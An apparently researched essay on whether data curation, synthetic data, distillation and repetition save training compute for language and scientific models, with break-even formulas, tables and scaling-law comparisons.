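Some proteins can switch between two very different folds. The review *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* discusses a version of AlphaFold2 retrained without the alternative shapes of proteins. The retrained model predicted 57% of the missing shapes correctly, mostly where the change was small or moderate, but it consistently failed on fold-switching proteins whose second shape was not in the training set. A developer who pruned the data by average accuracy could easily delete examples of these second shapes, because they are too rare to affect the average much.

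### Sampling turbulence

Simulations of turbulent flow produce too much data to train on all of it. In *Intelligent Sampling of Extreme-Scale Turbulence Datasets*, Brewer, Kashi and colleagues (2025) worked with datasets of up to 12 terabytes, and the largest collection they describe is 414 terabytes. They wanted to train models on a small sample that still includes the rare, violent parts of a flow, which a random sample may miss.

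Their method, MaxEnt, groups the data into clusters by a quantity such as density and compares the clusters' distributions using relative entropy:

D = Σ p log(p/q)

Here p and q are the probabilities of the same value in two clusters. D is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. MaxEnt draws more samples from the clusters that differ most from the others. It uses this rule first to choose small cubes of the flow, then to choose points within each cube.

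In one case of stratified turbulence, where layers of different density affect the flow, training on the MaxEnt sample used about 85 kilojoules. Training on points from another sampling method used 1,000 kilojoules, and training on "full" data used 3,183. The paper's claim of a 38-fold reduction in energy comes from comparing the "full" data with the MaxEnt sample. MaxEnt also generally gave a lower loss in the stratified cases.

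The comparison has several weaknesses. The "full" data are all the points in selected cubes of 32 × 32 × 32 points, not the whole simulation. The paper also uses a different type of network for dense cubes than for scattered points, so some of the saving may come from the network. The comparison also uses training losses, which don't show how well the models predict new flows.

The saving is also small compared with the compute needed to produce the data. Even the "full" run used less than one kilowatt-hour, whereas the largest turbulence simulation to date ran on 8,192 nodes of the Frontier supercomputer. MaxEnt selects points after a simulation has finished, so it can't reduce the compute used for simulation, as active learning can.

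MaxEnt had less of an advantage for turbulence that looks the same in every direction, where all the sampling methods gave relatively high losses. Brewer and colleagues also trained MATEY, a larger model meant for many kinds of flow, on 10% samples. Random sampling gave a validation loss of 0.252 and used 486 kilojoules, while MaxEnt gave 0.262 and used 514. They had expected MaxEnt to beat both random sampling and full data, but concluded that this was "only partially supported". In a simpler test, predicting the drag on a cylinder, MaxEnt's results varied less from run to run than those of random sampling.

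## The cost of selecting and producing good data

Most of the multipliers reported for language models leave out the compute that went into the data. A full account subtracts it:

net saving = R × (C₀ − C₁) − S

C₀ is the compute for one training run on uncurated data, and C₁ is the compute for a run that reaches the same performance on curated data. R is the number of runs that use the curated data, and S is the compute spent on curation. Setting the net saving to zero gives the break-even number of runs:

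R* = S / (C₀ − C₁)

If curation takes S compute and reduces the compute for each training run from C₀ to C₁ = C₀/m, where m is the compute multiplier, the savings equal S after R* = (S/C₀) × m/(m − 1) runs. When curation takes half as much compute as an uncurated run, R* is 1 for a multiplier of 2 and 2.5 for a multiplier of 1.25. In the second case, the developer has to train three models to save compute overall.

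In *When Data Selection Pays for Itself*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that selection saves compute within a single run if ρ < 1 − α. Here ρ is S/C₀, the compute used for selection divided by the compute for the original run, and α is the share of the original training tokens that the model still processes. They point out that a random subset always meets this condition, since choosing it takes almost no compute, so the formula is useful only if the smaller run matches the larger one's performance. D4, a method that removes near-duplicates and increases variety in web text, meets the condition. It cut about 4,300 GPU-hours from a training run and used about 888 to analyse the documents, or about a fifth of the hours it saved.

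### Break-even for a web corpus

*The FineWeb Datasets* reports that a small model needed 262 billion fewer tokens of FineWeb-Edu than of Matrix to reach the same MMLU score. Based on figures in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), training a model of similar size, with 1.6 billion parameters, takes 9.6 H100-hours per billion tokens, so the saving is about 2,500 H100-hours per run. *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) estimates that scoring 15 trillion tokens, the size of the FineWeb pool, takes about 6,000 H100-hours with a classifier based on a language model. By this rough estimate, the filtering saves more compute than it uses by the end of the third run.

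The result depends heavily on model size. An 8-billion-parameter model takes about 49 H100-hours per billion tokens, so if it saved the same number of tokens, its first training run would save twice the compute used for scoring. A developer who needs only 38 billion good tokens can score about 440 billion tokens instead of the whole pool, because the classifier keeps about 9% of the text. That takes about 175 GPU-hours. A simple fastText classifier needs no GPUs and can score the full 15 trillion tokens in 1,000 hours on 80 CPUs.

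The example understates the compute needed for the filter because it leaves out the large language model that graded pages to train the classifier. In the multilingual project *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025), three large models took about 24,500 H100-hours to grade text, while scoring the web corpus took 23,000 hours on A100s, an older and slower chip. Matrix had also been curated, so the example doesn't compare the filter with raw text.

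Rewriting text takes more compute than scoring it. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes FinePhrase, a corpus of 486 billion tokens that a 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote from web pages in about 14,700 H100-hours. The paper estimates that REWIRE, an earlier corpus of 400 billion tokens, took about 352,000 H100-hours with a 70-billion-parameter model. Neither corpus comes with a compute multiplier, so the last two rows of this table assume that each corpus halves the compute needed to train an 8-billion-parameter model that would otherwise train on a trillion tokens.

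| Curation | Model trained | Curation (H100-hours) | Saved per run (H100-hours) | Break-even runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring 15 trillion tokens | 1.6 billion parameters | 6,000 | 2,500 | 2.4 |
| Scoring 15 trillion tokens | 8 billion | 6,000 | 12,800 | 0.5 |
| Rewriting, FinePhrase | 8 billion | 14,700 | 24,400 (assumed) | 0.6 |
| Rewriting, REWIRE | 8 billion | 352,000 | 24,400 (assumed) | 14.4 |

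Most of the extra compute for REWIRE was probably unnecessary. Niklaus and colleagues tested rewriting models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters and found little benefit above 1 billion, even when the model trained on the rewritten text had 6.2 billion. One exception was REWIRE's complicated prompt, which worked better with a 4-billion-parameter model than with a smaller one.

Rewriting text takes more chip time than a FLOP count would suggest. *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training* (2025) estimates that writing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter of the model that writes it, while training on a token takes 6 per parameter. At those rates, writing FinePhrase should take about a third of the compute needed to train a 1.6-billion-parameter model on it. It took about three times as much chip time as the training (30 H100-hours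 per billion tokens, against 9.6). The writing model also has to read the source page, and producing text one token at a time tends to leave much of a chip idle.

### Fine-tuning on a fixed total budget

In fine-tuning, data selection is less likely to save more compute than it uses, because the training run is short. In *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, Yin and Rush (2024) counted the compute for both selection and training against one budget. They fine-tuned more than 600 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on between 2.5% and 100% of a 96-million-token collection of instructions and answers. They tested the models on factual knowledge (MMLU), difficult reasoning and following instructions.

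Researchers compared random selection with four methods that rank examples by their usefulness for the target test. The table shows each method's compute as a share of one full fine-tuning pass.

| Method | What it measures | FLOP | Share of a pass, 7B model | Share of a pass, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Words shared with sample test questions | 10^8 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Embeddings | Similarity in meaning, judged by a small model | 4.4 × 10^16 | 1% | 0.1% |
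| Perplexity | How well a 7B model predicts the text | 1.5 × 10^18 | 34% | 3% |
| LESS | Whether training on the example would move a 7B model's parameters in a useful direction | 8.3 × 10^18 | 184% | 17% |

When Yin and Rush counted only training compute, LESS consistently gave the best models. When they also counted the compute used to select the data, BM25 and embeddings beat both LESS and perplexity for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. LESS can't save compute on a single run of a 7-billion-parameter model, because ranking the examples takes more compute than training on all of them. LESS and perplexity first outperformed BM25 and embeddings at 70 billion parameters. Yin and Rush conclude that many powerful selection methods are almost never the best use of compute.

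To find where the balance changes, they fitted this curve to the results of the smaller models:

P = P₀ + (P_max − P₀) × (1 − e^(−λC/C_full))

P₀ is the score before fine-tuning, P_max is the highest score that fine-tuning can reach, C is the compute for selection and training together, and C_full is the compute for training on everything. λ measures how quickly a method turns compute into a better score. Extending the curves suggests that the trained model has to be about 5 times larger than the selecting model for selection by perplexity to be worthwhile, and about 10 times larger for selection by gradients, the signal LESS uses. The 70-billion-parameter runs support the ratio for gradients. The ratio for perplexity implies a model of about 35 billion parameters, a size that was not trained.

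LESS can also be worth its compute when a developer has several target tasks, since the developer can compute the gradients of the training examples once and reuse them for each task. With a 7-billion-parameter model on MMLU, LESS matched the best low-compute methods when 10 tasks shared the compute and beat them at 20. With a 13-billion-parameter model on the instruction test, 5 tasks were enough to make LESS worth its compute.

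These ratios are rules of thumb for one setting. Every run made a single pass over its data, and Yin and Rush did not test the trained classifiers that developers use to filter web text. Such classifiers use much less compute per token than LESS, and pretraining runs are long enough for the training compute they save to exceed the compute spent on filtering.

### What compute-aware selection adds

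Yin and Rush treat the compute budget as a limit on how much selection a developer can do. In *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection*, Wan, Zhang and Jin (2025) argue that it should also determine which examples to choose. They divided 45,000 training images from CIFAR-10 into five equal groups with noise levels from 0% to 90%, then let their method, CADS, decide how much to draw from each. With enough compute to process 90,000 images, CADS used almost only the clean group. With enough for 225,000, it also drew on the group with 22.5% noise, and the resulting model classified 67.2% of test images correctly, compared with 65.1% for a model trained on the clean group alone. The longer run would otherwise repeat the clean images so often that new, slightly noisy ones become more useful.

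Wan and colleagues put the compute needed to find this mixture at (5/A + 2γ) times that of an ordinary training run, where A reflects how often the developer reuses the result and γ is below 1. With A = 5, that comes to between one and three full runs, although the paper gives only 2γ. They consider this compute secondary because a selected dataset can serve many later models. That may be true, but the compute spent on selection means their accuracy gains are not yet net savings.

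Another approach is to select data during training. Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) note in *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* that most leading methods still rank the data once beforehand because repeated ranking takes too much compute. MATES, which Luo and colleagues discuss, avoids much of that computation by training a small model to predict which texts will help. Selection took 21.7% of the total compute for a 410-million-parameter model and 11.5% for a one-billion-parameter model. The larger model matched one trained on randomly selected data while using 43.3% of the compute, including selection, which is a net multiplier of 2.3.

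The recent work therefore refines Yin and Rush's finding more than it contradicts it. Selection that takes a lot of compute can be worthwhile when the trained model is much larger than the selector or when many training runs use the same selected data. Neither condition held in small image experiments like those of Liu and Han, and simple strategies did better.

### Who pays for a public corpus

When a developer publishes a curated corpus, later users can set S to almost zero. They save compute from their first run, even if the maker never recovers the compute it used. Luo and colleagues therefore separate the user's question, which is only whether the corpus is worth applying, from the question for the maker or society as a whole, which is whether all the uses together justify the compute that went into it.

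SYNTH, a synthetic corpus from the company PleIAs and several universities, has unusually complete accounts. *It's All Training* (2026) describes how models expanded 58,698 Wikipedia articles into almost 80 billion tokens. Producing the final corpus took 6,145 H100-hours, and training a 600-million-parameter model on it took 843. The total for that model depends on who is counting:

- For someone who downloads the corpus, it is 843 H100-hours.
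- If the four models in the paper share the corpus equally, it is 2,379.
- If one model has to pay for everything, it is 6,988.

A model trained on educational PDFs, but otherwise identical to the SYNTH model, took 1,019 H100-hours, including a short round of fine-tuning. It averaged 25.1% on 22 multiple-choice tests, about what guessing would give, while the SYNTH model averaged 42.2%. The paper says SYNTH wins at equal compute, but that counts only the compute used for training. When the chip time used to produce the SYNTH corpus is included, the SYNTH model took 2.3 times as much chip time as the PDF model, even with the corpus's share split between four models.

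Models can share a filtered corpus only while it remains suitable. A new web crawl has to be scored, and a model with a different purpose may need a different filter.

### Trial runs, experts and environments

SYNTH's 6,145 hours are less than half of the 16,044 H100-hours the team used in total. The other 9,900 went on exploratory development. Niklaus and colleagues list SYNTH at 4,000 hours, which suggests that papers report such figures inconsistently. In experiments for their own corpus, FinePhrase, they generated over a trillion tokens, more than twice as many as the corpus contains, and trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens to test each recipe.

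Curation took a smaller share of compute in *MobileLLM-R1* (2025), which describes reasoning models with under a billion parameters. Choosing the data took about 6,800 GPU-hours, including 400 for trial runs that left out one dataset at a time, and training took about 38,600. Curation therefore reduced total compute for the first model if the same result would otherwise have needed more than about 45,400 GPU-hours of training, which is only 1.18 times the training hours actually used.

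Measures of compute leave out the cost of human labor. *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (2024) estimates that paying research assistants $15 an hour to label 1,000 short texts would cost about $187, which works out to 45 seconds per text. Having a language model label them and training a small classifier on the results costs under $15. At the assistants' cost per text, grading the 460,000 pages used to build the FineWeb-Edu classifier would cost about $86,000. Doctors and mathematicians charge far more than $15 an hour and take longer than 45 seconds on a hard example, so expert data can be expensive even when the dataset is tiny.

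Reinforcement-learning environments require both human work and computation. An environment is a set of tasks with a way to check the results, such as programming problems with automatic tests. People have to design the tasks and make sure that a model can't pass the checks by cheating. The model then makes many attempts at each task and learns from their scores, so it has to generate far more text than it would read in ordinary training. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) gives a small example, in which a billion-parameter model learned to rewrite text by making eight attempts per document and receiving a score for each. Training this rewriter took 26 H100-hours and the rewriting took 33, compared with 162 for training the 400-million-parameter model that used the text. Together, the first two steps took 27% of the total, and this share fell to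 19% when the model trained on the text had 1.1 billion parameters.

### Distillation moves compute from student to teacher

In ordinary training, a language model learns from each position in a text only which token actually came next. In distillation, a stronger model (the teacher) can also give the model being trained (the student) its probability for every possible next token. The student then learns how likely each token was according to the teacher, so it gets more information from the same text. If the teacher's probabilities are not available, the student can train on text that the teacher writes.

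DistilBERT (2019), from the company Hugging Face, is a well-known early example of distillation. It has 40% fewer parameters than its teacher, Google's BERT, and keeps about 97% of BERT's score on a set of language tests. Training took 90 hours on eight V100 chips, or 720 chip-hours. That is about 3% of the compute used to train RoBERTa, a later and more heavily trained version of BERT that took a day on 1,024 such chips. Neither number includes the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT was trained to imitate.

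Producing SYNTH, a recent corpus, involved an extra step. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first answered 81,264 requests, generating 133 million tokens. Smaller models trained on these answers then wrote the corpus, which is about 600 times larger. The 16,044 H100-hours exclude the compute used to train Gemini and generate its answers.

The compute used to generate a teacher model's answers should be counted as part of the compute for training a student, since each student needs either its own set of answers or a published set shared with other students. The teacher's compute can exceed the compute used to train the student. If a 70-billion-parameter teacher processes every token that an 8-billion-parameter student trains on, the teacher uses about 140 billion FLOP per token and the student about 48 billion.

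It is harder to decide whether to count the teacher's training. The case against counting it is that the teacher already exists, usually because its developer wanted to sell access to it, and one more student adds nothing to the compute used to train it. Counting all of that compute for every student would also count the same run many times. The teacher's training is irrelevant to a company deciding how many chips to rent.

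An estimate of how much compute a capability requires has to include the compute used to train the teacher model. A student may need little compute because it copies the teacher, so its low total doesn't show that its developer could have reached the same performance alone. The difference between copying a capability and developing it independently also matters in the disputes over distilling American models and in how laws count the compute behind synthetic data. If a developer trains a teacher only to produce a student, all of the teacher's training compute belongs in S. If the teacher has many uses, a proportional share is more reasonable, although outsiders rarely know enough to calculate it.

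Synthetic data can improve a model even when no stronger model produces it. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, a 400-million-parameter model averaged 46.8% on nine tests after training on repeated text and 50.3% with text rewritten by a billion-parameter model. When an earlier version of the 400-million-parameter model did the rewriting, the average was 49.8%, which is 86% of the gain from the larger rewriter. The method still relied on outside models to score the rewritten text. The developer of the world's strongest model has to rely on methods like this because it has no stronger model to generate its training data.

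## Whether the savings hold for larger models and limited data

Most of the multipliers in the previous sections come from models with at most 8 billion parameters and developers who still had plenty of text. Whether they hold for larger models depends on which constants in the scaling law curation changes. If a developer splits each budget well between model size and data, the loss above the unavoidable minimum E falls roughly as a power of training compute:

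L − E = K/C^γ

If curation lowers only the coefficient K, the compute multiplier is the same at every budget. With γ = 0.15, for example, a 10% lower K gives a multiplier of (1/0.9)^(1/0.15), or about 2. If curation changes the exponent γ, the multiplier grows or shrinks with scale. Here are three datasets that all start with a multiplier of 2 at 10^20 FLOP, compared with uncurated data whose γ is 0.15:

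| Compute of the curated run (FLOP) | γ stays at 0.15 | γ rises to 0.16 | γ falls to 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10^22 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 10^24 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| 10^26 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 0.8 |

In the last column, the curves cross at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and beyond that, training on the curated data wastes compute. An experiment would have to be very precise to distinguish an exponent of 0.14 from one of 0.15.

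### Curation changes the exponents too

In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) fitted separate scaling laws to 23 datasets made from Common Crawl. They made 14 by filtering out material such as offensive pages, garbled text and duplicates. The other nine contained text rewritten by a language model, either alone or mixed with web pages. They trained over 100 models on each dataset, more than 2,000 in all, and no model saw the same example twice. The runs on filtered datasets went up to 8 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens, and those on datasets with rewritten text went up to 3 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens.

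All five constants in the Chinchilla formula changed with the data, but stronger filtering did not steadily improve them. The exponent for model size, α, rose after offensive pages were removed, fell after garbled text was removed and rose again after deduplication. Exponents and coefficients also tended to rise together, with opposite effects on the loss. The fitted curves therefore cross, and the best dataset at one scale can be worse than another at a larger scale. The ranking also depends on whether compute, data or model size is the limit.

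A worse exponent doesn't always matter in practice. In one set of fits, removing exact duplicates lowered β, the exponent for data, from 0.171 to 0.156, but it also lowered the coefficient B from 442 to 157. At 10 billion tokens, this halves the data term B/D^β. The worse exponent would cancel this advantage only at around 10^30 tokens, which is far more text than exists.

The paper claims that removing exact duplicates, which made up 17% of the text, makes training 100 times more compute-efficient. If the duplicates were useless but harmless, removing them would make training only 1.2 times more efficient. The saving can be larger because repeating a few texts many times harms the model. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which repeating 0.1% of the training data 100 times made a model significantly worse. Flat loss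 curves also magnify the saving, because matching even a small improvement in loss then takes much more compute.

Even so, the factor of 100 is hard to believe. It comes from fitted curves that extend far beyond the training runs, and it conflicts with another of the paper's estimates. Training on text with near-duplicates also removed supposedly takes 10 times less compute than training on text with only exact duplicates removed, and 300 times less than training on the original text. Those figures imply a factor of 30 for removing exact duplicates. The fits also put E at 0.50 before deduplication and 0.05 after, and the lower value implies that a large enough model could predict language almost perfectly.

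Ardalani and colleagues examined this problem themselves. The standard fitting method gave an E below 0.1 for 59% of 299 combinations of training and test data. A more stable method reduced this to 3.3%, and the differences between filters remained. This is good evidence that curation changes more than one coefficient, but it does not make the size of the extrapolated savings reliable.

### Why small experiments can still rank datasets

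In DataComp-LM, by contrast, Li and colleagues found that small models ranked curation methods much as large ones did. Both results can be true because rankings change slowly. The smallest models in that comparison used about 1/280 of the compute of the largest. In the last column of the table above, a 280-fold increase in compute reduces the multiplier from 2.0 to 1.4, so the curated data stay ahead, but with a smaller saving. The correlation between small-model and large-model results was also stronger when the models were closer in size, which fits a slow change in rankings. The two projects also measured different things, since Li and colleagues scored answers to test questions and Ardalani and colleagues measured loss.

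Some advantages last over an even wider range of compute. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, text chosen to resemble benchmarks beat the DataComp-LM selection at every budget from 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP. But a developer who uses a small experiment to choose between two datasets that perform similarly could easily pick the wrong one for a run 10,000 times larger.

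### Good text runs out

Even if the exponent stays constant, strict filtering saves less compute once the good text runs out. The DataComp-LM filter kept 3.8 trillion tokens, but a trillion-parameter model needs about 20 trillion at the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Its developer would have to make about five passes over the filtered text or use worse text as well.

Muennighoff and colleagues measured how quickly repeated text loses its value. They trained more than 400 models, with up to 8.7 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens, counting repeats. With U unique tokens and R repetitions after the first pass, they estimate the equivalent amount of fresh text as:

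D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

R* is a fitted constant of about 15. A few repetitions are worth almost as much as fresh text, but even endless repetition is worth no more than 16 times the original data. In the largest comparison, an 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion.

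The formula shows what repetition does to a compute multiplier. Suppose a filter triples the value of each token, and the alternative is a single pass over plentiful unfiltered text:

| Passes over the filtered text | Fresh-text equivalent, as a multiple of the unique tokens | Average value of a processed token | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 100% | 3.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 93% | 2.8 |
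| 16 | 10.5 | 66% | 2.0 |
| 40 | 14.9 | 37% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 16.0 | 16% | 0.5 |

By about 45 passes, the filter no longer saves any compute.

Muennighoff and colleagues also tested filters on a 4.2-billion-parameter model that trained on 84 billion tokens in every run, counting repeats. Keeping only the quarter of the text that a model trained on Wikipedia predicted best improved the results, even though the larger model then had to train on that text almost twice. Deduplication did not improve results on 19 language tasks. It left 21 billion tokens, which the model trained on four times. Replacing up to half of the text with Python code did not worsen results on those tasks, so code can delay the shortage of text.

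### The best filter depends on the budget

In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) studied the same trade-off in image-text models. They started with 128 million pairs from DataComp and trained CLIP models on 32 million to 640 million pairs, counting repeats. At 128 million, a common filter that keeps the 10% of pairs whose image and text match best raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 points. Beyond 450 million, when the model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times, the unfiltered pool gave better results.

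To predict the best filter for a given budget, Goyal and colleagues ranked the pairs by quality and divided them into tenths. They trained models separately on each of the best four tenths and estimated how useful each tenth's pairs are at first and how many repetitions halve that usefulness. By its fourth repetition, the best tenth was less useful than fresh pairs from the third-best tenth. They then used these estimates to predict results for mixtures that were not part of the fitting. The best choice for ImageNet accuracy was the top 10% for budgets up to 100 million pairs, the top 20% up to 350 million and the top 30% beyond that.

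These cut-offs apply to one small model and one pool. Goyal and colleagues note that the unfiltered data might take longer to catch up in a larger pool, because doubling the pool quadruples the number of image-caption comparisons available to CLIP.

The evidence for text is less consistent. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports that the best share of data to keep rises from 3% at 10^20 FLOP to 30% at 10^23, even without repetition. The 30% figure is an extrapolation, since the largest runs used 10^22 FLOP. Nait Saada and colleagues found no clear trend in their tests of a quality classifier and suspect that the extrapolation explains the difference.

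Results from two other projects favour strict filters. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, found that training for up to ten passes over a strictly filtered dataset can beat training for one pass over a dataset that contains it and is ten times larger, if the developer adjusts the training recipe. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports a similar advantage for German models with up to a billion parameters.

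Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, reach the opposite conclusion for developers with almost unlimited compute. They took a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and applied five filters, which kept between 2% and 50% of it. They then trained models of different sizes for as many passes as seemed useful. Given enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters reached a lower loss when trained on the unfiltered sample than when trained on any filtered version. Adding documents with their words in random order also eventually improved the 330-million-parameter model, probably because related words still appeared in the same document.

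The disagreement is mostly about training budgets. Fang and colleagues compare ten passes over good text with one pass over the larger dataset, while Mohri and colleagues let the model repeat both until it stops learning. Their strictest filter left only 14 million tokens, which a model would exhaust quickly. They also tested the second-strictest filter, which kept 13% of the text, on samples of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters. By extrapolation, training on the full 240-trillion-token pool would beat training on that filtered text only at about 10^30 FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP by the 6ND rule, or about 26,000 times less. For any run near that size, these results give no reason to stop filtering.

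### When data efficiency raises compute demand

So far the aim has been to reach the same performance with less compute, but a developer with spare compute and too little text wants a model to learn more from the same data. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that each year the supply of web text grows by about 3% while pretraining compute grows fourfold. If these trends continue, more developers will be in this position.

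With 100 million tokens of training data, Muennighoff and colleagues reached the lowest loss by using 20 to 60 times as many parameters and passes over the data as the best single-pass run. This cut the loss by more than half but took about 7,000 times as much compute.

Kim and colleagues found that ordinary training on 200 million tokens eventually makes a model worse, because it starts to memorize the text. The best loss they reached this way was 3.75. They then increased weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero, to as much as 30 times the usual strength. With this change, the loss kept falling as models got larger, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. Averaging the predictions of several models lowered the estimated limit to 3.17.

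The 5.17-fold data saving described earlier refers to that last limit. The best single model actually trained performed as if it had 2.09 times as much data, and the best group, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, as if it had 3.75 times as much. If each of the five made 16 passes over the data, as the paper's rule of thumb for groups suggests, training them took about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP in total. That is roughly 11,000 times the compute needed to train, in a single pass, a model of the size the Chinchilla proportions give for this much text.

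A developer can train one model to replace a group of models, which takes less compute to run but adds to the compute used for training. Kim and colleagues trained one 300-million-parameter model partly on text generated by a group of eight such models, and it kept 83% of the group's advantage.

The paper also applies the method to mathematics, starting from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. A group of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on 73 billion. The paper reports this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. But each of the eight models made at least two passes over the 4 billion tokens, so together they processed at least 64 billion tokens and saved little or no compute.

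The gain may be the same at every scale. Kim and colleagues fitted loss against the amount of data for each recipe and got nearly equal exponents, between 0.23 and 0.24, so only the coefficient differed. But they used only four dataset sizes, from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens.

### How much data can compute replace?

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, argue that larger models gain less from this exchange. They extend the Chinchilla formula as follows:

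L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β

D is the amount of fresh text, and D′ now stands for the extra tokens, either repeated or paraphrased. η is the value of an extra token relative to a fresh one and ranges from 0 to 1. As D′ grows, η falls, so the total value of the extra tokens approaches a ceiling of R* times D. Muennighoff and colleagues used the same kind of ceiling, with a single R* for all models. Qin and colleagues let R* depend on model size and the number of fresh tokens per parameter.

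The experiments used models with 14 million to 600 million parameters, trained on 30 million to 30 billion fresh tokens and up to 120 billion extra ones, and took over 250,000 H100-hours. At 20 fresh tokens per parameter, the fitted constants give a ceiling of about 14 for a 30-million-parameter model and 4 for a 600-million-parameter model. Extending the formula to 7 billion parameters gives 1.5. Compute can therefore replace a lot of missing text for a small model, but a large one soon becomes "data-bound", meaning that only new text helps.

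Paraphrasing has a higher ceiling than repetition for models below about 50 million parameters and a lower one above about 190 million. Qin and colleagues extrapolate that paraphrasing becomes ineffective at 7 billion parameters and above when text is plentiful. This fits poorly with the gains that DatologyAI and Nvidia measured when they added rewritten text to the training data of 8-billion-parameter models. The two companies used different methods and judged their models by test scores, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. Qin and colleagues don't count the compute used to write the paraphrases.

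For the 8.7-billion-parameter model that made four passes over its data, the repetition formula with the constants from Qin and colleagues predicts a loss about 2% higher than with fresh text, while Muennighoff and colleagues measured a loss 0.5% higher. The two teams used different text, but the gap suggests that the newer formula may overestimate the harm from repetition in large models.

Qin and colleagues found that repeated tokens lose value as the number of tokens per parameter rises, but *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) finds the opposite. With 5 tokens per parameter, the value of a repeated token fell from about 0.9 of a fresh one at two passes to zero or less at eight. With 300, it fell only to 0.65. This matters most for small models that developers deliberately overtrain. A second pass was nearly as good as fresh text at every ratio, so the safest conclusion is that developers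 can train on their text twice.

### The distance to the largest models

All of these results come from models much smaller than Llama 3.1 405B, which dates from 2024:

| Source | Largest model (parameters) | Training data | How many times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 8.7 billion | Up to 900 billion tokens, counting repeats | 47 |
| Ardalani and colleagues | 8 billion | Up to 200 billion tokens, without repeats | 51 |
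| Mohri and colleagues | 7 billion | Samples of 0.67 to 10 billion tokens | 58 |
| Kim and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 0.2 to 1.6 billion unique tokens | 289 |
| Qin and colleagues | 600 million | 0.03 to 30 billion fresh tokens | 675 |

The gap in compute is even larger. Training the largest model that Ardalani and colleagues used for filtered text on the most filtered tokens they used would take 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, about 1/20,000 of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. When they extended their curves to that scale, the recommended model size differed between datasets by a factor of up to 14.

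Whether a filter is estimated to save compute can depend on the formula used to value repeated text. A trillion-parameter model that needs 20 trillion tokens but has only 3.8 trillion good ones would make about five passes over them. Those passes are worth about 90% as much as fresh text of the same quality under the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, but 26% under that of Qin and colleagues. If filtering triples the value of each token, the compute multiplier is 2.7 under the first formula and 0.8 under the second, in which case the developer would do better with a looser filter.

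## From cheaper training runs to total demand for compute

When a model takes less compute to train, its developer can buy fewer chips, train a better model on the same chips, or buy more chips because each one now earns more. Total demand depends on which option developers choose, how quickly the compute needed for a given result is falling, and how much of that fall comes from data.

### How fast compute per result is falling

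Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the best-known early estimate. They collected results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, all scored on how well they predict a few standard texts, mostly from Wikipedia. They then fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which the value of each parameter and each token grows at a constant yearly rate:

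N_eff = N × e^(g_N × t) and D_eff = D × e^(g_D × t)

Here t is the number of years since a starting date. Because training compute is proportional to N × D, "effective compute" grows at the rate g_N + g_D even if the number of chips stays the same. The fit implies that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to multiplying effective compute by about 2.7 each year, with a 95% interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

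Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues are wary of this number because their data show no gain as large as 10,000-fold. Actual training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so more compute contributed more than better methods. They also note that D_eff can rise because the text improved or because models learned more from the same text, and their method can't separate the two.

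Anson Ho, one of the paper's lead authors, revisited the question in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho's best guess is now a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The new figure also covers post-training (later stages such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning), about which developers publish very little.

The interval is so wide because the evidence is poor. One common method finds models of similar ability and plots how their training compute falls over time, but with only a handful of models this can produce absurd results, such as a 30,000-fold fall in a year. Statistical models like the one from 2024 assume that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high. Distillation adds another error, because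 most estimates count the student model's training compute but not the teacher's.

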